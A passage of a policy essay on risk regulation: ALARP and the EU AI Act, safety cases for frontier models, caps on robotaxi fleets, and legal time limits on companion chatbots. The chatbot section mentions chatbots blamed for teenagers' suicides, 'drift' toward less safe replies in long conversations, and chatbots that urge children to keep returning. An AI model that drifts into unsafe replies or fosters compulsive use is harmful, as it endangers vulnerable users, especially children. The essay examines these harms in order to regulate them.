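Their best evidence comes from medical devices, where the rules already used the same phrase. The international standard for managing device risks had treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could weigh costs. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised European version of the standard ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew where a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep the cost analysis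 in a separate document. Assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof of compliance, and the term seems to have meant little more than current good practice in the industry.

This is good evidence that companies will go on weighing costs even when the law forbids it, and that a ban may only hide the calculation from the auditor. It doesn't show that devices became less safe. A strict standard can also help a regulator, because a company cannot respond to every request for a safeguard by saying it is too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that "reasonable" is a value judgement, and they want regulators and the people affected to help make it.

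The European Parliament's 2023 amendments came close to a reasonableness standard. They would have required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", reduced "as far as technically feasible", and weighed against the system's benefits. The final Act of 2024 kept "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably" from the test of acceptability. It also limits Article 9 to risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This compromise leaves the question of cost open, since a technically feasible safeguard can be prohibitively expensive.

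In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that the Act nevertheless contains ALARP. He matches prohibited uses to the unacceptable band, high-risk uses to the tolerable band, and minimal-risk uses to the broadly acceptable band. On his reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

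That would be a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the article doesn't mention gross disproportion. The match with HSE's bands is also loose, because HSE places an activity in a band according to how likely it is to kill someone, whereas the AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. A hiring tool that ranks 50 applicants is therefore in the same tier as one that ranks 5 million, and the main harm from either is unfair treatment rather than death. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and leaves it to standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

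EU law has a separate principle of proportionality, which binds the regulator. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measure must suit its aim, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. The paper applies this principle to the tests that regulators require for the most advanced general-purpose models. It warns that regulators may ask for too much or too little if they have no method for deciding when a test justifies its burden.

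The bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 9 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, no provider has yet had to show under Article 9 that its residual risk is acceptable.

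### ALARP in safety cases for frontier models

Some safety engineers want to apply ALARP to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They would use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

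Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. Most AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model passes its tests. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash when tested.

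They propose that developers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from the rest, and finally record who accepts the remaining risk. One of their examples is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the "risk owner", here the developer, must accept it or spend more to reduce it. Under ALARP, the owner may stop once the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

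They also raise a serious problem. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, and extinction is treated as infinitely severe, the expected harm is infinite. Any safeguard that lowers the probability then has infinite value, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it, so the developer would never be allowed to stop adding safeguards. Refusing to release the model may not solve this. If refusing also carries some chance of extinction, perhaps because a less careful company releases a model instead, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

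Feakins and colleagues reply that ALARP eases the difficulty, because a risk owner who considers further reduction grossly disproportionate may deploy the model anyway. Other industries do work this way, but this doesn't solve the problem. To call a cost disproportionate, the owner must compare it with a finite loss, so they have to assume that the loss is finite.

The test does work on paper if the loss is finite. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, at £2 million each, extinction would cost £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowered its probability by one in a billion would be worth £16 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to buy it at any price up to £160 million. But nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a thousand. If the true reduction were one in a trillion, the safeguard would be worth £16,000, and if it were one in a million, £16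 billion.

The method is more promising for narrower systems. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a quantitative test for complex models in safety-critical engineering, including neural networks. The test weighs the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs against the benefits. If a model helps schedule bridge inspections, engineers can at least estimate how often bridges fail and how much harm a failure causes.

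For extinction, a limit like HSE's top band seems better suited than the cost comparison. A regulator could set a probability of extinction that no developer may exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. The regulator would not have to put a price on extinction, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability.

### Auditing reasons instead of readings

A duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable can allow very dangerous systems if it sets no upper limit on risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that, for a new technology, ALARP may be too strict when it demands further improvements to a system that is already acceptably safe, and too lax when nobody has a practicable way to make the system acceptable. For example, a driverless car maker that has tried every affordable safeguard may satisfy the duty even if its car still crashes too often.

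Auditing whether a risk is ALARP also takes more judgment than auditing a dose limit. An inspector can check a radiation worker's dose by comparing a badge reading with 20 mSv. For ALARP, the inspector must ask which safeguards the company considered, whether it left out any good ones, how it valued the harm, and what disproportion factor it used. Two competent inspectors can disagree on every point. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but the providers choose them. An auditor can therefore confirm that a hiring tool met its provider's target for errors and still not know whether the target was good enough.

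British planning policy applies both kinds of test to a new nuclear plant. A minister weighs factors such as biodiversity and water supply, but the test for the number of people living nearby is pass or fail. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains the formula, which counts residents within 30 kilometres and gives more weight to those who live closer. The test compares the weighted totals with benchmarks equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre in any 30-degree slice of the surrounding circle and 1,000 across the whole circle. This test is close to an exposure limit because it caps how many people an accident could reach. A developer can work out the result before buying land, and an objector can check it from population data.

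The number can also become outdated. The weights are based on how radioactive iodine would spread after a hypothetical accident, and Fingleton wants the criterion revised to reflect the safety of modern reactors. A duty based on reasons can adapt to a better design without a rule change.

Whether companies do too much or too little under a vague duty probably depends on whom they have to persuade. A British nuclear company needs its regulator's permission to operate, so it tends to adopt more safety measures than it thinks reasonable. Under the AI Act, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, most providers of high-risk systems will certify themselves. A provider that does too little to reduce risk may therefore hear no objection until someone is harmed.

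## Caps on the number of driverless vehicles

American law already has an exposure limit that applies to some driverless cars. With an exemption from the regulator, a manufacturer may produce up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet federal safety standards. The rule is older than driverless cars, but it now covers any robotaxi (a driverless taxi) built without the manual controls that those standards require. States have added their own limits, including one of ten cars.

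### The federal cap

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, mirrors, lights, airbags and other equipment. Many of these standards assume a human driver; the brake standard, for instance, requires a pedal. A company may not sell a car without a brake pedal, or put it into commercial service, unless it has an exemption under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code.

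NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out four grounds for an exemption:

| Ground | Limit on numbers | Longest period | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Only for makers of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years | It tried in good faith to comply |
| New safety feature | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | The feature is at least as safe as the standard |
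| Low-emission vehicle | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | Safety does not fall unreasonably |
| Equivalent overall safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies |

A robotaxi company will normally seek an exemption on the ground that its vehicles are as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can attach conditions that last for the life of the vehicle.

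The cap applies to vehicles produced in a year, not vehicles on the road, so a company that used its full allowance would have 5,000 after two years, and more if NHTSA renewed the exemption. Each manufacturer has its own allowance, so ten companies could together produce 25,000 vehicles a year. The number of vehicles is only a proxy for exposure, because a taxi that works all day may cover several times as many miles as a family car. The statute does not tie the figure of 2,500 to a crash rate, whereas the American dose limit for radiation workers came from a judgement about acceptable risk.

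### Zoox's exemption

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes a robotaxi with two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox at first certified that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification in March 2023 and inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 the agency gave Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations. Zoox then decided to apply for an exemption.

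In August 2025 NHTSA allowed Zoox to run a demonstration programme, but only with vehicles on an agreed list and with restrictions on charging for rides. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption the same month. It asked for the full 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice inviting public comment.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it had granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi without manual controls. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, had sought one for its Origin shuttle but never received it (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*). Zoox's exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and applies to parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, windscreen wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026).

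The finding of equivalent safety seems to concern the vehicle's equipment more than its driving. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle (republished in Carrier Management, 2026). He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate properly. Zoox's fleet then had 105 vehicles, too few to determine this from crash records.

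NHTSA therefore made the exemption conditional on a continuing supply of information. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary of the decision, and Carrier Management describe these reporting duties:

- Zoox must report every month on events such as disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and citations for moving violations.
- It must report incidents within set periods and supply crash data, video and police reports.
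- It must report inappropriate stops on the road.
- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must publish maps of where its vehicles operate.

Other conditions restrict the service itself. Trained remote assistants, all based in the United States, must be available at all times. The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride without a companion. NHTSA can suspend or revoke its permission, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

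NHTSA uses an "operational authorisation" to limit where and how Zoox's cars may run, and it can tighten or relax those limits without reopening the exemption. The cap on the number of cars is fixed, but for now it matters less than these limits, because 105 vehicles are only about 4% of one year's allowance.

Reports of citations and serious crashes are easier to check than others because police keep their own records of them. A lane departure that causes no collision may appear only in Zoox's logs, so NHTSA would have to examine a sample of those logs itself to find out whether the company had failed to report any.

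NHTSA has promised oversight that will evolve with Zoox's technology, and according to Baker Donelson, the agency wants to use the reported data to help write a national standard. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* warns that a standard built this way could suit Zoox and keep competitors out. The risk is real while Zoox is the only company with such an exemption, but NHTSA can reduce it by collecting the same data from other companies.

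### City and state caps

A federal exemption makes the vehicle legal, but a company may still need state or local permission to run a taxi service, and those permits can have their own caps.

In June 2026 Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in and around Las Vegas during its first twelve months. The Nevada Transportation Authority allowed ten in an interim order dated 27 July. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) describes the order's other terms. The cars must stay within an approved area along the Las Vegas Strip and may not carry passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. They may not pick anyone up at the main airport or within a quarter of a mile of it. Tesla must provide "appropriate human supervision" and report crashes, security incidents and system failures within five working days. Zoox has a cap of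 100 vehicles in Las Vegas and runs about 50.

Nevada caps the number of cars in service, which is a closer measure of exposure than the number produced each year. Together with the restriction on roads, the cap also limits the severity of crashes, because crashes at lower speeds kill fewer people. An inspector can count the cars by sight, because each must carry the word "Robotaxi".

California used a cap as an emergency measure in 2023. On 10 August the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its active fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise complied. The cap was 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

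The smaller fleet still had a serious crash on 2 October, when another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety information, saying that Cruise had at first shown officials video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. Although the state had counted the cars correctly, it depended on Cruise's recordings to learn what the cars did.

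In London, the main argument for a fleet limit has been congestion. As mayors, Boris Johnson and Sadiq Khan both asked ministers in the 2010s for the power to cap minicab numbers, but ministers refused. Plans by Waymo, Google's sister company, and the British firm Wayve to run robotaxis in the city raise the question again, partly because a car with no driver to pay is cheap to keep circling between passengers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers cannot permit a taxi-like driverless service in London without the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The authority could therefore object to a large fleet, although the Act sets no number. Regulators can raise a cap meant to prevent crashes as the cars become safer, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a congestion cap because safer cars take up the same amount of road.

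### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. It uses the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate has since moved between about 1.1 and 1.4.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, then:

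probability of no deaths in *M* miles = e^(−*rM*)

For 95% confidence, the company needs so many miles that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *M* gives:

*M* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *r* = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

That is the best case; if one person dies, the company needs about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence. Even cars that were 80% safer than human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so they would have a 45% chance of causing at least one.

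The next table shows what different caps would mean, assuming each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, or about 137 miles a day.

| Vehicles in service | Miles per year | Deaths per year at the human rate | Time to drive 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Tesla's cap in Las Vegas) | 500,000 | 0.005 | 550 years |
| 100 (Zoox's cap in Las Vegas) | 5 million | 0.05 | 55 years |
| 2,500 (one year's federal allowance) | 125 million | 1.4 | 2.2 years |
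| 5,000 (Tesla's request in Las Vegas) | 250 million | 2.7 | 1.1 years |
| 90,000 (one year's allowance under a bill in Congress) | 4.5 billion | 49 | 22 days |

With 2,500 vehicles, a year without a death would prove little. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 26% chance of such a year, and a fleet twice as deadly would have a 7% chance. The two-year exemption is also slightly too short for Zoox to drive 275 million miles. If Zoox built its full allowance at a steady pace, its fleet would grow from zero to 5,000 vehicles, average 2,500, and drive about 250 million miles. With its July fleet of 105, Zoox would need 52 years to reach 275 million.

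A cap delays the evidence that could justify lifting it, without making that evidence safer to collect. At the human fatality rate, 275 million miles of driving would cause three deaths on average, whether the fleet had 2,500 cars or 90,000.

The cap reduces the harm done before a regulator can react. Suppose a software update makes the cars twice as deadly as human drivers, and NHTSA needs three months to notice the problem, investigate it and stop them. In that time, a fleet of 2,500 would drive about 31 million miles and cause 0.3 more deaths than human drivers would over the same distance. A fleet of 90,000 would drive 1.1 billion miles and cause 12 more deaths than human drivers would. The danger of a large fleet depends heavily on this delay, so monthly reports and the power to stop every car at once could justify a higher cap.

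Companies can collect evidence faster by counting injuries. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which 2,500 robotaxis would drive in 11 days. A large fleet is unlikely to avoid every injury, but injuries are frequent enough that a regulator could directly compare the fleet's rate with that of human drivers within months.

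But injuries are only a proxy for deaths. A car may be very good at avoiding low-speed collisions and still fail in the rare situations that kill people, such as when a pedestrian is lying in the road. The comparison with human drivers also has to cover similar driving conditions. The national death rate includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, so a robotaxi that never leaves the Las Vegas Strip should beat it easily. After every software update, it is also unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

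### The proposal to raise the cap to 90,000

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would raise each manufacturer's annual cap from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, which would have raised the cap in yearly steps from 25,000 to 100,000, but the Senate never passed a matching bill.

The industry's main argument is that no company can build a business on 2,500 vehicles a year. If a new robotaxi cost a hypothetical $1 billion to develop, a company recovering that over two years would need $200,000 per vehicle under the present cap, but less than $6,000 if it could make 90,000 a year. Companies can avoid the problem by fitting their software to ordinary cars, but then they must keep controls that no passenger will use and give up designs that might be safer or easier to enter in a wheelchair. Supporters of Zoox's exemption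 included disability rights groups, cyclists and road safety organisations, according to Reason.

Supporters also argue that delay leads to more deaths. If robotaxis were half as deadly as human drivers, and each mile they drove replaced one driven by a human, a fleet of 90,000 would prevent about 24 more deaths a year than a fleet of 2,500.

Opponents can use the same arithmetic. If the cars turned out to be twice as deadly as human drivers, the larger fleet would cause 49 more deaths a year than human drivers would, and the smaller fleet about one more. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has long opposed higher caps, arguing that exemptions should not become a way to sell large numbers of vehicles that do not meet the standards. All the cars in a fleet also run the same software, so one fault can affect every car at once. In July 2026 Zoox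 recalled its entire fleet because the cars might not detect heavy smoke. Transport workers' unions opposed Zoox's exemption on safety grounds, although Reason attributes their position mostly to fear for their members' jobs.

The opponents' strongest point is that the United States has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help produce one. Morrison expects the first standards before the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. A cap of 90,000 would let companies deploy very large fleets before there is an agreed test of their driving. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for the driving system, but the strength of that case depends on evidence, much of which has to come from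 driving on the road.

The need for evidence justifies a higher cap, but not one 36 times as high. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis would drive 275 million miles in under seven months. Congress could raise the cap in stages as each company's crash record improved, rather than on a set schedule as in the 2017 bill. This would give manufacturers a route to mass production and limit the damage if an early fleet performed badly.

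The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* calls it the leading bill on autonomous vehicles in this Congress, but reports that the House committee responsible for car safety left major provisions on such vehicles out of the vehicle bill it approved. In May, a different committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that includes a framework for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. By August, according to Baker Donelson, efforts in Congress to update federal vehicle safety rules appeared to have stalled.

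### Driverless cars outside the cap

The federal cap applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. Waymo uses modified Jaguars that still have steering wheels and pedals, so it can run as many as state and local rules allow. Its December 2025 software recall, issued because cars were passing stopped school buses, covered more than 3,000 vehicles. The risk in both Waymo and Zoox vehicles comes largely from the driving software, but only Zoox has a federal cap, because its vehicle lacks a steering wheel and pedals, which passengers wouldn't use in either company's vehicles.

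Tesla avoided the cap another way. It certified that its Cybercab meets every applicable standard instead of seeking an exemption, although the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Commercial service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. American law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and states that the agency will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. One of the main questions is how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. For example, if a rule about brake pedals covers only cars with human drivers, a driverless car does not have to meet it.

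Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, does not think the Cybercab could comply with the standards under any reasonable reading. International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* also quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety. He predicted that Tesla might offer a "creative interpretation" of the rules that regulators would need years to resolve, while the cars continued to operate.

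The audit has not yet produced a published finding. Tesla has answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public version of its response contains no information. Outside engineers therefore cannot check Tesla's reasoning, but the audit has not necessarily failed, because NHTSA may have the full answers. Zoox also withheld parts of its application, but the public could read a redacted version and comment on it before NHTSA decided.

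In its audit of Zoox's certification, NHTSA took 21 months to give the company its inspection findings and 29 months to close the case. At the same pace, the Cybercab audit would end in February 2029. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* put the Cybercab fleet in September at only a few dozen, so few people are exposed so far. But Tesla began production in April, and if it had built about 1,000 cars by September, it was making them at a rate of roughly 2,400 a year. Any real growth in production would take it past the number an exemption would have allowed.

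If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla could apply for an exemption, as Zoox did, and would then have to accept its cap and conditions. Manufacturers have a reason to interpret the standards loosely, because a company that certifies its own car faces no federal limit on numbers until NHTSA decides otherwise, while one that admits its car falls short may make only 2,500 a year.

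NHTSA may make the federal cap irrelevant to robotaxis before Congress decides whether to raise it. The agency is rewriting its standards on brakes, wipers, mirrors, lights and other equipment to allow for cars without drivers, and expects that individual vehicles may then no longer need exemptions. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes. After that, a robotaxi without a steering wheel could comply without an exemption, and state permits such as Nevada's would be the main limit on how many a company could run.

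## Time limits on conversations with chatbots

A time limit on a chatbot applies to each user separately, as a dose limit does to each radiation worker, whereas a cap on robotaxis applies to a company's whole fleet. Enforcing the time limit therefore requires someone to know how long each person has been talking. Lawmakers took up the idea after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Google and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, settled several lawsuits over such deaths in January 2026. One concerned a 14-year-old who had become obsessively attached to a Character.AI bot.

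### Reminders and ceilings

Four laws and a federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *CHATBOT Act* (2026), deal with the time people spend on chatbots.

| Rule | Who it covers | What the company counts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures (in force since 15 July 2026) | All users | Continuous use | A reminder about time every 2 hours |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | All users | Continuing conversation | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every 3 hours |
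| California's SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Users known to be under 18 | Continuing conversation | A reminder to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every 3 hours |
| California's Adam's Law (most duties from 1 July 2027) | Under-18s | Continuous use and daily total | Use stops after 1 hour without a break or 2 hours in a day, unless a parent changes the setting |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | Under-18s | Time on one company's chatbot | Use stops at a limit the parent sets |

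The first three are trigger thresholds. A user in Shanghai or New York who reaches one sees a message and can continue. Adam's Law comes closest to an exposure limit because it requires the company to stop the child's use, but the time limit is a default that a parent can change.

China's rule covers services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. It exempts customer service, work assistants and similar tools. The two-hour reminder applies to every user, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the final text. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, but the final text puts it in a sentence separate from those duties. Companies must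 also offer a "minor mode" with optional time limits, but the rule doesn't set their length. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18.

A rule about continuous use depends on what counts as a break, and neither the Chinese text nor California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a break. Suppose a company decides that ten minutes away ends a session. A user could then talk for 1 hour 55 minutes four times, with ten-minute breaks in between, and spend 7 hours 40 minutes on the app without seeing the Chinese reminder. A rule based on total daily use would cover this user, but only Adam's Law has one.

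According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have sent the three-hour notice to every user and barred chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. The final law limited the notice to users known to be minors and dropped the ban on rewards. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill because it might unintentionally have stopped minors from using chatbots altogether, according to his statement quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026).

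Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that it replaces SB 243's duties toward minors. Besides the two ceilings, the law requires companies to turn off push notifications for children by default and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or urging the child to return often.

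The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, sets no specific time limit. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, in which a parent could limit their time. A teenager would need a parent's consent, and if the parent did not also set up a family account, the company would have to fix the teenager's settings at the "most protective" level. Taken literally, that would mean a limit of zero minutes, which would make the consent pointless, so each company would probably choose its own strictest option. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Like the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

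A rival bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for under-18s. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that another Senate committee approved it 22–0 in April, after removing a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human.

The penalties vary widely. China's fines run from about $1,500 to $15,000, or up to $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health, and regulators can also order a service to stop. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, New York can seek up to $15,000 a day. Over a year, that is about $5.5 million. Under Adam's Law, the penalty for negligence is up to $5,000 per affected child, so a company that failed to apply the ceilings to 100,000 children could owe up to $500 million.

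Adam's Law also requires an independent audit every two years. For existing services, the first is due by 1 January 2029, eighteen months after the ceilings begin to apply. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not have to submit or publish the results, which probably exempts most firms that make only companion chatbots from doing so. In China, companies assess themselves. Their reports must cover users' ages and how long they use the service. Provincial officials review the reports each year and may inspect a company that has skipped an assessment.

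### Whether more hours do more harm

The experiment that campaigners cite most readily comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a version of the chatbot with a kind of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. The conversations covered a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic, or anything the participant liked.

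At the end, participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive) use. The table gives the main regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting score. A plus sign means a worse result.

| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
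|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Researchers, at random | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these are statistically significant, and all are small. People who used the chatbot more also socialised less.

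Only the last row bears on time limits, and it covers the one factor that the researchers did not randomise. Loneliness may lead people to talk more to a chatbot, rather than result from it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it does not account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative. The researchers also did not preregister a question about time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists two preregistered questions, one about voice and the other about topic.

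Even the first three rows are not purely randomised comparisons, because they compare people who spent the same time per day, and the assigned version affected how long people spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Those who used text for six minutes a day were therefore unusually keen for their group, whereas six minutes was about average with the engaging voice.

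In the experiment, the engaging voice increased time spent with the chatbot by 42% compared with text, although some of this may be because speaking takes longer than reading. So a company can change people's exposure by changing the product, without setting a time limit.

The average participant also talked to the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. California's daily ceiling is more than four times the heaviest user's average. A lawmaker who based a two-hour limit on this trial would have to extrapolate from small doses to large ones, whereas radiation regulators extrapolate from large doses to small ones. The American limits are for children, but the participants' average age was 40. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companions as with assistants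 like ChatGPT.

In the California legislative committee's analysis, a group supporting tighter chatbot rules cites the MIT and OpenAI finding and correctly calls it a correlation. The group also says that chatbots have already had a "particularly harmful impact on children", which a trial of adults cannot show.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the drop. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) included a control group. For a week, participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness fell after every session, and was clearly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days. These ratings measure relief just after a conversation, but dependence could still build up over months.

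The sponsors of the CHATBOT Act give a different reason for limiting time. They write in their summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, that long conversations increase the risk of "drift", in which the chatbot begins to behave less safely. Drift and dependence call for different limits. If the problem is drift, ending the conversation and clearing the chatbot's memory should solve it, and the child could start again straight away. The bill partly reflects this, since it would let parents set how many messages the chatbot may draw on before deleting them. If the problem is dependence or lost sleep, starting a new conversation doesn't help, and only the total time spent matters.

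Drift is also much easier to measure. A company or an auditor could run thousands of simulated conversations of different lengths and count the unsafe replies at each point. That would give a dose-response relationship for the chatbot's behavior, but not for the effects on its users. To measure those effects, researchers would have to randomly assign heavy users different time limits, such as one hour, two hours or no limit, and follow them for months.

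### Whether limits reduce heavy use

A time limit is of little use if people get around it. The closest precedent is China's limit on video games, which from November 2019 allowed under-18s 90 minutes of play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the rule began as before it. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of less than a factor of two was too small to matter, so they reported no meaningful change. An analysis of the stricter 2021 limits gave a similar result.

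The study's weakness is that its records did not show which players were minors. If under-18s held 10% of the heavily played accounts and the rule halved that share, the total would fall by only 5%, which growth in adult gaming could easily hide. The study is good evidence that the limits did not greatly change Chinese gaming overall, but it cannot rule out a real effect on children.

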